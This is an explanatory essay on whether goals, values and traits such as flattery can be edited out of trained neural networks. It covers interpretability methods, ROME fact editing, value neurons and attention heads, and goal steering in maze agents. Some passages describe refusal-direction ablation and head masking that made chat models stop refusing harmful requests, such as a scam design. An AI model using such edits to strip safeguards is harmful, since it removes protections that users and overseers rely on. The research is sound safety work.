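# Can goals and values be edited out of a trained neural network?

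## What a clean edit of a disposition would require

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed in a file that the network's owner can copy, inspect and change. So in principle a developer can alter how a network behaves without building a new one. It is an open question how much a developer can change this way, especially when the target is a disposition, such as a goal, value or character trait. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations.

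People who disagree about the dangers of AI also tend to disagree about how easily it can be corrected. In September 2023 the researcher Nora Belrose argued, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, that AI systems are easier to correct than people because developers have "full read-write access" to them. Neuroscientists cannot record most of what happens in a brain, because electrodes reach a tiny fraction of its 86 billion neurons and scanners detect little more than blood flow and coarse electrical activity. For an artificial network, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how to adjust every weight to improve whatever score the developer has chosen. Belrose claimed that repeating these adjustments, a process called gradient descent, would almost surely weaken an AI's secret plan to kill someone, since the calculation covers the whole network and such a plan does nothing to raise the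 score. Later that year Belrose and Quintin Pope made the case at greater length in *AI is easy to control*.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky expanded on this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online companion. The companion's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* compares today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do, but nobody can do this for a language model. Yudkowsky and Soares add that reading an AI's thoughts would not automatically let anyone rearrange them.

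The two sides were partly arguing about different things. In the comments under *Quick takes*, Pope answered that the argument had almost nothing to do with reading the weights, because optimization works even when the person running it has no idea how the network functions. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggested that everyone grant two facts. Anyone who trains a language model can view all of its billions of weights and run gradient descent on them, but explaining why that model printed "apple" rather than "banana" might still take decades. Decades may be too pessimistic, but otherwise both seem right, and together they don't settle whether a disposition can be edited out. A developer who optimizes against flattery ends up with weights that score well on a flattery test, but many different sets of weights would do that. In some of them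 the disposition is gone, and in others it remains but doesn't show in the situations the test included.

### What there is to edit

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes neural networks as long chains of simple mathematical operations on strings of numbers that represent words. The weights determine what those operations do. Engineers arrange billions of weights in repetitive structures and refine them by processing trillions of words, according to Lawfare's discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Changing an activation affects only that run, whereas changing a weight affects every later run.

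Interpretability is the study of what these numbers mean. According to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, conventional wisdom held for decades that nobody could work this out. Most of the work so far concerns activations, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as asking what the AI is thinking. They consider this easier than asking why the AI is thinking it, which would require explaining the weights.

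Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. This running vector is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of layer $l$ on token $i$ as two additions:

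$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention part, which consists of several units called attention heads, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of artificial neurons that works on each token's vector separately. Both take the stream as input, or "read" it, and add their output back, or "write" to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The layers change the stream only by addition, which matters for editing. At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it.

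A list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many researchers suspect that models represent properties as directions in this space. On this view, the further an activation lies along the direction for humour, the more humour there is in what the model is processing or about to write. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions for properties including truth, sentiment, language and topic. If this is right, researchers have a simple way to change a model's behaviour, called steering, in which they add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs.

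On the same If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares praise an intervention of this general type. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found strong activations associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 if both are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky noted that the same bug in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix. This is impressive debugging, but nobody would want to leave those activations suppressed in a model that also has to answer questions about history.

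Finding a usable direction is often the hard part. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rebuild each of the first network's activations as a sum of as few "features" as possible, each with its own direction. If this works, a person can guess what a feature stands for from the texts on which it is active. An editor can suppress the feature by subtracting its contribution whenever it is active.

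The other family of edits is fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The developer doesn't need a theory of where the network stores anything. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A LoRA adapter trains far fewer numbers by restricting the change to a low-rank one (the product of two thin matrices). For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536. In both cases, the difference between the new weights and the old is a list of numbers, so the developer can also try subtracting it.

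### Localized, low-dimensional, distributed

Suppose a chat model flatters its users. Where in the network is the flattery?

A disposition is localized if a few identifiable components carry it, such as a dozen neurons or one attention head. It is low-dimensional if a few directions carry it, no matter how many components read and write those directions. It is distributed if many components and many directions carry it together, so that removing a small part cannot remove the whole.

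People often infer one of these claims from another, especially "localized" from "low-dimensional". A trait is low-dimensional if its signal lies along a few directions in the residual stream, and localized if only a few parts of the network produce that signal. For example, flattery could come from forty layers that each add a little to the stream along the same direction. Deleting neurons one at a time would then suggest that flattery was everywhere in the network, even though measuring the stream would reveal a single direction. Conversely, one layer might produce the whole trait using fifty directions.

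A direction also doesn't usually match a single neuron. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) combines two coordinates, and a real direction may combine thousands. In *Representation Engineering*, the blogger glebrazgar argues that switching on a "morality" neuron would almost certainly not make an AI moral, because a neuron often takes part in several concepts and a concept usually involves several neurons.

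If researchers find one direction that turns flattery on and off, they have found something that controls the behaviour, but not necessarily everything that makes it up. The direction might act only as a switch, while the abilities that flattery relies on, such as spotting what a user is proud of and phrasing a compliment, are spread through the rest of the network. Removing the direction would then leave those abilities in place.

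### Removing flattery from a very small model

To find a flattery direction, we can average a model's activations over prompts on which it flatters, do the same for prompts on which it doesn't, and subtract the second average from the first. In a residual stream only three numbers wide, suppose the averages are (2, 1, 0) with flattery and (0, 1, 0) without. The difference in means is (2, 0, 0). Dividing it by its length, 2, which is the distance between the two averages, gives the unit direction $r = (1, 0, 0)$. The subtraction cancels whatever the averages have in common, here the 1 in the second place.

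Arditi and colleagues used this method to study how chat models refuse harmful requests. They averaged over 128 prompts of each kind, at every layer and at several token positions, which gave them a large set of candidate directions. They then tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that best removed refusal when erased and best produced it when added, while otherwise changing the model little. So this procedure yields a direction that researchers have already selected for its effect on behaviour.

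Erasing the direction from an activation means projecting it out:

$$x' = x - r\,r^{\mathsf T}x$$

The product $r^{\mathsf T}x$ measures how far $x$ lies along $r$, and the formula subtracts that much of $r$ from $x$. For $x = (1.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.7)$, the product is 1.5, and the subtraction leaves $(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.7)$.

Erasing a trait requires intervening in more places than adding one. Arditi and colleagues could add a trait at a single layer because later layers read whatever is in the residual stream. To erase one, they had to project its direction out at every layer and token position, because if they had erased it only at layer 10, layer 11 could have written it again.

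The same edit can go into the weights, so that nobody has to intervene while the model runs. Let $W$ be a matrix through which some component writes to the stream. The edited matrix is

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\mathsf T}W$$

With $r = (1, 0, 0)$ this sets the first row of $W$ to zero. For instance:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

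Given the input (1, 1), the old matrix writes (1.5, 2, 1) and the new one writes (0, 2, 1), which is the old output with the flattery projected out. Because the stream is a sum, it contains nothing along $r$ if nothing added to it does. The edit therefore has to cover the embedding matrix (which supplies each token's starting vector), the positional embeddings if the model has them, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix of every layer, and any output biases. The change to each matrix is simple (it has rank one), but a model with 32 layers has 64 matrices to change before counting the embeddings. If one component is left out and writes (0.8, 0, 0.3), the stream again has 0.8 of flattery in it for every later layer to read. Arditi and colleagues show that the complete weight edit is equivalent to projecting $r$ out of the activations at every step.

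Projection sets the coordinate along $r$ to 0, which is also not always the right value. It is right in the example because the plain, unflattering replies average 0 along $r$. If the two groups' means were instead (7, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0), their difference would still be (2, 0, 0) and the formula would be the same, but projection would set the coordinate to 0 when the plain replies average 5. The later layers may never have received such an input in training. Setting the coordinate to 5 would disturb the model less.

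Editing out flattery can also affect unrelated concepts. Suppose the model represents "this text is about cooking" along (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Projecting out $r$ turns this vector into (0, 0.8, 0), with length 0.8. A later component that detects cooking by measuring along the original direction then reads 0.64 instead of 1. Steering can cause the opposite error. If a developer adds 2 units of flattery, the cooking detector's reading rises by 1.2.

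The usual explanation for why the two overlap is superposition. Three dimensions have room for only three directions at right angles to one another, and 4,096 dimensions have room for only 4,096. A language model seems to represent many more properties than that, so some of their directions have to overlap. The model can tolerate this overlap because few of the properties matter in any one text.

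The example exaggerates by using an overlap of 0.6. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, which would reduce the cooking detector's reading by about 0.02 percent. I would worry more about overlaps between related concepts than about these accidental ones. Flattery plausibly has something in common with warmth, tact and encouragement, and a wider network would not remove that overlap.

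An SAE feature may do better here. When flattery is at 2 and cooking at 1, the stream holds (2.6, 0.8, 0). Projection removes the whole first coordinate. If an SAE had separated the two properties correctly, it would subtract only flattery's contribution, (2, 0, 0), and leave cooking intact at (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Finally, flattery might have a second cause. Both groups of prompts averaged 1 in the second coordinate, so the subtraction cancelled it. But suppose that in long conversations, which neither group included, this coordinate rises to 3 and makes the model flatter. Projecting out (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) unchanged, so the model would still flatter. Projecting out both directions would fix this, but it would also destroy the cooking feature completely, because (0.6, 0.8, 0) lies entirely within the subspace they span. Each direction an editor adds to remove more of the trait also risks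 damaging more of the model's other features.

### Four tests

A clean edit has to pass four tests, and they call for different experiments.

Effect means that the edit removes the behaviour, so a model that used to flatter on certain prompts no longer does. Even this takes some care to measure, because a count of compliments will also fall if the model has become curt or incoherent.

Selectivity means that the edit leaves the model's other behaviour and abilities unchanged. After an edit to remove flattery, the experimenter has to test general knowledge, reasoning and fluency, and above all the behaviours most closely related to flattery. An edit that also stops the model from praising good work removes something the developer wanted to keep, and broad benchmarks could easily miss that loss.

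Coverage means that the behaviour is gone in every context, including long conversations, other languages, role-play and any others the editor didn't sample when looking for the direction. No experiment can establish this completely, but researchers can search hard for a context in which the trait comes back and report how thoroughly they searched.

Durability means that the behaviour does not return under further training or pressure. The weight edit above could be undone, even though it sets the flattery component of every matrix that writes to the stream to exactly zero, because it leaves unchanged the components that read flattery from the stream and act on it. A rank-one change to a single matrix would be enough to restore their old signal, and a short round of fine-tuning could produce such a change.

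A change in behaviour alone passes only the test of effect. The three-number model could stop flattering on the prompts used to find the direction and still fail the other tests. It could become worse at answering cooking questions, keep flattering in long conversations, and regain the rest of its flattery after a little retraining.

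## Looking for values in particular neurons and attention heads

The most direct way to edit out a disposition would be to find the few components that produce it and change only those. The best-developed attempts at this kind of editing target facts, which are easier to study than values because a prompt like "Paris is located in" has a right answer. The probability that a model gives to "France" shows how well it has learned that fact.

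### Finding and rewriting a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, and rank-one model editing (ROME), a method for changing that fact.

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The first run is normal, and the experimenter saves all the activations. In one published example the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second run the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001. The third run uses the same noise, except that at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the damaged activation with the saved one and lets the later layers compute as usual. The tracing effect is the probability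 that this brings back:

$$\text{effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

If the probability rose to 0.4, restoring the activation would have recovered 43 percent of the probability lost to the noise. In practice, experimenters restore five or ten adjacent layers at once. Averaged over many facts, restoring the MLP blocks in the early and middle layers had an especially large effect at the last token of the subject.

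ROME then edits one of those blocks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied the method to a different kind of language model, gives a clear account of the steps. The last matrix in an MLP block, $W$, works like a lookup table. It receives a vector called a key, which depends on the subject, and returns a vector called a value (which here has nothing to do with ethics). Suppose an editor wants the model to place Paris in England. The editor records the key $k_*$ that reaches $W$ at the last token of "Paris", uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "England", and adds a rank-one matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that $(W+\Delta)k_* \approx v_*$. The simplest matrix that does this is

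$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\mathsf T}}{k_*^{\mathsf T}k_*}$$

This formula also shows where side effects come from. If the key for Paris is (1, 0) and the key for Marseille is (0.6, 0.8), Marseille receives 60 percent of the change meant for Paris. ROME reduces these side effects by using statistics on the keys of many other subjects, so that $\Delta$ responds mainly to whatever is unusual about the key for Paris.

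Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Ordinary fine-tuning changed every target fact in GPT-J, but the model then got nearly 90 percent of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. With ROME, the model did much better on those prompts, and the edits still carried over to paraphrases. When the researchers varied the layer, edits generalized best around the 18th, close to the layers that tracing had identified. They concluded that they accurately understood where and how the model stores facts.

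### Why a successful edit is weak evidence about location

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked that conclusion one fact at a time. If ROME works because it edits the place where the model stores a fact, it should work better on facts that tracing locates at the edited layer than on facts it locates elsewhere. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, many of which traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from ROME's default of layer 6. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers, ran ROME at the same layers, and scored each edit by the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

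At layer 6 the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers it was near zero. A regression using only the layer ROME had edited explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

The average edit achieved 99 percent of the possible gain at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little variance for tracing to explain. The choice of layer probably predicts edit success mostly because of failures at that last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is the closest of these to removing a disposition. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on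 average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Their proposed explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the layers that store it, since "[m]any layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because later layers receive the residual stream, a running sum of what earlier layers have added. If layers 3 to 8 each add a little "France", one edited layer elsewhere can add enough "England" to outweigh them. The model then outputs "England" although the layers that supplied "France" are unchanged. Such an override could remove a disposition's effect and still fail on coverage and durability.

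So a successful edit shows that changing a component can change the behaviour, but not that the behaviour was located there. To show that, an experimenter would have to compare many components and find that edits work in proportion to how strongly the localization method picks out each one, and that the same edit fails elsewhere. Hase and colleagues point out that most studies that validate a location by editing it test neither. Their evidence comes from short English prompts about facts in two fairly small models, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

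Failed edits can mislead too, because later layers can compensate for a part that an experimenter has removed, an effect called self-repair. Suppose an early attention head adds 0.8 of some signal to the stream, and a later head adds 0.7 only when the signal is missing. Deleting the early head lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.7, so the experimenter concludes that this head hardly mattered, even though it had been producing the whole signal. Deleting only the later head changes nothing. The experimenter has to delete both to see what they do. An editor who removes the main source of a disposition may therefore find it almost intact, and one who removes several sources at once will have trouble telling which of them mattered.

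Editing a fact can also affect more than that fact. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested ROME and three later methods on a two-layer network trained on synthetic facts, and used the term "representation shattering" for the damage that edits can do to a model's wider representations. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) examined the edited weights. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, which changes how similar the rows of the edited matrix are to one another. This pattern helps an investigator identify the edited layer and the type of relation that was changed, such as "is located in". It may also be possible to undo edits detected this way.

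### Neurons that push towards a value

*CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME and other fact editors, almost unchanged, to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL. It treated the phrase describing an action as the subject and edited a default layer instead of using causal tracing to choose one. Skipping the tracing is reasonable given Hase and colleagues' result. But a verdict on one action is a single association, like the location of Paris, while a value is supposed to show up in thousands of situations that nobody listed in advance.

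Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a broader aim in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. Their method, NeVA, works with the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as Achievement, Power, Benevolence and Tradition. For each value, they trained linear classifiers on a model's residual stream, using 100 pairs of contrasting texts, and kept only those that were more than 95 percent accurate on held-out texts. Each classifier gives a direction in the residual stream, and in each layer they picked the 3 percent of MLP neurons whose output vectors pointed most strongly along or against that direction. In Llama 3 8B, they selected about 430 neurons per layer from layers 11 to 26, or almost 7,000 in all.

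The edit changes these neurons' activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone:

$$m' = m\,\bigl(1 + \mathrm{sign}(m)\,\mathrm{sign}(s)\,\beta\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $s$ is the similarity between its output vector and the value's direction, and $\beta$ is the strength of the edit, usually 0.9. If a neuron points towards Achievement and has activation 2, the edit raises it to 3.8. If the same neuron has activation −2, it is pushing away from Achievement, and the edit raises the activation to −0.2. For neurons that point away from Achievement, the edit lowers the activation instead.

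Yang and colleagues measured each value by giving the model 100 open-ended dilemmas and having another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, label whether each answer favoured that value. With Llama 3 8B, the share of answers favouring Achievement rose from 6 to 52 percent. ConVA, an earlier steering method, reached 28 percent.

These figures probably reflect both how strongly the model favours a value and how little it weighs the other side. GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to label an answer "No" if it gives any sign of weighing pros and cons, so a model that carefully discusses both sides scores close to zero however much it favours Achievement. When asked whether David should help a friend move house if it means missing a weekend away with his partner, the model with the Benevolence edit began "Of course!" and listed ways to help. The edit may well have strengthened Benevolence, but it also stopped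 the model from treating the question as a dilemma.

The study is more useful on selectivity, because Yang and colleagues also measured changes in the other nine values. They call an unwanted increase in one of these "value leakage". For a target value $i$ and another value $j$, the leakage score is the rise in $j$ from steering towards $i$, divided by the rise in $j$ from steering towards $j$ itself. A score of 1 would mean that steering towards Achievement raises Power as much as steering towards Power does. The average over all 90 pairs was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA, and the remaining leakage under NeVA was mostly to related values.

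That improvement is real, but probably smaller than it looks. The leakage score divides a side effect by the gain on the target value, so a method with a larger gain gets a lower score for the same side effect. On Achievement, ConVA's gain was 22 points and NeVA's was 46, so an accidental rise of 10 points would count as 0.45 for ConVA and 0.22 for NeVA. The score also counts every decrease as zero. If steering towards Power made a model much less benevolent, the score would show no leakage from Power to Benevolence, though I expect people concerned with safety would care most about that side effect.

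NeVA mostly preserved the models' general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3 8B fell from 65.7 to 64.1 percent, the same drop as under ConVA, and Qwen2.5 7B stayed level. All the dilemmas were single questions, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts through a long conversation.

This seems to answer Hase and colleagues' objection only in part. As their one control for location, Yang and colleagues edited the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which left the model close to its unedited behaviour, so the choice of neurons matters. But they chose neurons whose output points along the value's direction, so amplifying them pushes the residual stream that way almost by construction, whether or not the model normally uses those neurons to express the value. They picked the middle layers partly because editing the last ones made the text worse, and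 they did not check whether the neurons most similar to the direction had the largest effects. NeVA looks to me like a more selective form of steering, applied through neurons. These experiments also only strengthen values, so they provide little evidence about whether a value could be removed.

### Attention heads for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, tried removing values. They studied six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families and six properties: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For every attention head, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish good examples of a property from bad ones using only that head's activation at the last token. They called the heads with the most accurate classifiers "value heads".

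In Qwen3 8B, fewer than 3 percent of attention heads exceeded 80 percent accuracy for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness or coherence. Across the models, the heads for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness were mainly in the middle layers. Verbosity and complexity were spread more widely, with some information in many heads. This makes sense because a head can presumably detect that an answer is long without representing much about what it says.

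Ma and colleagues then masked the top 15 percent of heads for each property by multiplying their output by about 0.001, and compared this with masking the same number of random heads. Another model, Qwen3 30B, judged the answers. These are the shares of answers in Llama 3.1 8B that it judged to have each property, with harmlessness measured on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Property | Unedited | Random heads masked | Value heads masked |
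|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Harmlessness | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

For the first four properties, the chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones. Over five random draws, the difference was statistically significant in most models, though not for harmlessness in Yi-1.5 9B, where masking the value heads left the model slightly safer than masking random heads did on average. Masking a random 15 percent of heads still cut honesty by a third, so either honesty depends on much more than its value heads or the damaged model was writing worse answers in general.

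Worse answers are probably part of it. The published judging prompts have a slot for the model's answer but none for the question, and garbled text could easily count as dishonest or unhelpful. In one example, Qwen3 8B with its harmlessness heads masked no longer refused to design a lottery scam, but it repeated nearly the same sentence about sending the email to many people until the text cut off. Ma and colleagues offer perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, as evidence that general language ability survived. For Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text, they report 10.14 for the unedited model and the same figure with either value heads or random heads masked. Every other model shows the same pattern. It is hard to believe that masking 15 percent of a model's heads leaves perplexity unchanged to two decimal places when it changes the judged answers so much. I would put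 no weight on these figures until someone reproduces them.

The sets of value heads for different values also overlap heavily. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so the top 15 percent for each value is about 154. The honesty and harmlessness lists share 95 heads, whereas two random lists of that length would share about 23. Ma and colleagues assume in their theoretical argument that such overlaps are small, but the overlaps they counted are large. They also report that masking the heads for honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness affects the other two.

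Within the shared heads, though, the direction that separates honest from dishonest examples is nearly perpendicular to the one for harmlessness, at 94 degrees on average. Helpfulness and harmlessness are closer, at 64 degrees. Deleting a shared head removes both properties, but changing a single direction inside it might preserve one of them. Ma and colleagues' steering method does roughly this, by adding the direction for a property to the heads on its list. The gains were small. Honesty rose from 0.62 to 0.69 in Yi-1.5 9B and from 0.61 to 0.64 in Llama 3.1 8B.

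This design comes closer than NeVA to answering Hase and colleagues, because removing a component tests whether the behaviour depends on it. But the random heads came from anywhere in the network, while the value heads cluster in the middle layers. When editing facts, the choice of layer mattered much more than tracing, so a fair control would draw random heads from the same layers as the value heads. Also, a head whose activation lets a classifier detect honesty might only be reading information that other components put in the residual stream.

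The coherence results show how much such a list can depend on the choice of bad examples. When Ma and colleagues counted only the worst answers as bad, they got a different ranking of heads (its correlation with the original was 0.24). Masking the heads on the original list cut coherence from 0.79 to 0.22, but coherence was 0.85 when they masked those on the new list. They acknowledge that they have not fully established causality. Researchers who train the priority into a small synthetic model themselves at least know what they are looking for.

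### Values that resist shallow intervention

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how strong an intervention must be to change a model's values, but not where in the model those values are located. They gave models 242 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people, each under 625 different background situations, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, they compared four interventions: changing the prompt, asking the model to reason step by step, fine-tuning on examples, and fine-tuning on preferences between pairs of answers. They counted an intervention as effective if it changed a score by at least about as much as national populations typically differ.

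A prompt was enough to move the value past the threshold in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and value. Zhang and colleagues describe Power and Tradition as "deeply rooted" in both models, and the evidence for this is fairly good for Tradition. In Qwen, none of the four interventions moved Tradition past the threshold, and the largest shift was 0.227, from fine-tuning on examples. In Llama, the same kind of fine-tuning moved it by 0.551, while a prompt moved it by only 0.203. On a second dataset, prompts again failed to move Tradition past the threshold in either model.

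Zhang and colleagues also put a value in the resistant group when training moves it much further than a prompt does, even if the prompt has a sizeable effect. Power fits this description in Qwen, where a prompt moved it by 0.330 and fine-tuning on examples moved it by 0.835. On the second dataset, prompts were enough to move Power in both models. Elsewhere in the paper, a targeted prompt raised Qwen's Power score from 0.44 to 0.85. Power therefore seems to respond to prompts, and even more to training.

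The overall scheme was right about the least resource-intensive effective intervention in 14 of 20 cases on the second dataset. But prompting was the correct answer in 17 of those 20, so always guessing "prompt" would have been more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues report that when they steered one value to a target score, the other nine stayed close to their starting scores. Step-by-step reasoning, however, raised Hedonism and Achievement by about 0.05 on average across models, although they weren't trying to change either value.

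Hase and colleagues' objection applies to the phrase "deeply rooted", though not to the measurements here, because nobody picked out a neuron, head or layer. A score that doesn't change with the prompt could equally reflect a disposition spread through the whole network, one strong direction that prompts don't affect, or survey questions about religion and family that a chat model answers the same way whatever the prompt says. These possibilities call for very different edits, and researchers can't distinguish them with a questionnaire.

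## Changing a goal in a small network

It is hard to say what a language model's values are, even before anyone edits it. A network that only navigates mazes is easier to study, because researchers can compare where it goes before and after an edit.

### A maze network with two goals

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained such a network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. The network takes a picture of a maze as input and outputs a probability for each of five actions (moving in one of the four directions or staying put). It received a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which also ended the run. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

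This made the goal ambiguous. Heading for the cheese would have earned about the same reward as heading for the top-right corner, so training did little to favour either goal.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied what the network did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. They ran it on about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, and in many of the rest it carried on towards the corner. Three distances were enough to predict with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The network was more likely to go for cheese that looked close in the picture, even though straight-line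 distance shouldn't matter when it has to go around walls.

So the network seems to have at least two goals, and the maze determines which one it follows. If an editor removed only the cheese-seeking, the network would presumably still walk competently to the corner.

### Moving the target

The maze network is convolutional, so its early layers apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at plots and found 11 channels whose positive activations were at the cheese's location.

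To check that these channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The contrast was weaker when they averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. Action probabilities then changed by 1.26 percent when the other maze had its cheese at a random location and by 0.88 percent when the location matched. The same swaps in 11 random channels changed the probabilities by 0.54 and 0.60 percent respectively. The channels probably track the cheese, but they also carry other information.

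The best-known edit in the study changes a single number. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to some chosen square, and the network often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked across whole mazes, they took the cheese out and scored every square by

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

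where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step at position $i$ on the shortest path, and $t$ is the number of steps. On mazes 13 squares wide, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

Because of the root, $P$ is a typical probability per step, not a success rate for the whole path. If every step of a ten-step path had probability 0.647, the network would follow the whole path without a detour only about 1.3 percent of the time. The average also doesn't give a typical success rate, because it mixes squares where the edit works well with squares where it hardly works.

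The edit worked worst on squares far from the path between the starting point and the top-right corner, although it raised the probability of reaching a square at every distance. Putting real cheese on a square drew the network there more reliably than editing all 11 channels did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they didn't find. If so, deleting these channels probably wouldn't delete the goal.

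They also tried something closer to removal, which was to subtract a "cheese vector" from the activations at this layer while the network ran. The vector was the difference between the layer's activations with the cheese present and with it absent. Over 100 mazes, subtracting it made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, while adding it had no effect. With a similar vector for the top-right corner, adding it strengthened corner-seeking, but subtracting it did not weaken it. So when steering experiments only strengthen a value, as those on value neurons do, we can't assume that subtracting the same direction would remove it.

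In most mazes that Mini and colleagues looked at, subtracting the cheese vector made the network behave as if the cheese were hidden. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This looks more like an edit to the network's information about the maze than to its goal. To seek cheese, the network needs a record of where the cheese is and later layers that turn this record into movement, and the edit left those layers unchanged. If the cheese moved to the other side of the maze, the old vector would probably do nothing, so the edit would fail the test of coverage.

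### One set of channels for several targets

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examined whether a network had separate channels for each goal, which would make the goals easier to edit. The agent played a game in which it collected a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The network used the same channels for all four objects, at different levels of activation. Sparse autoencoders, which might have separated the targets into distinct features, showed the same pattern.

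A crude edit could still change the target. In a maze with no locks, the unedited agent went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94 percent of the time. The best offset in that layer made it go for the red key only 52 percent of the time, but an offset of 0.3 in an earlier layer raised this to 75 percent. It was hard to predict which offset would lead to which target.

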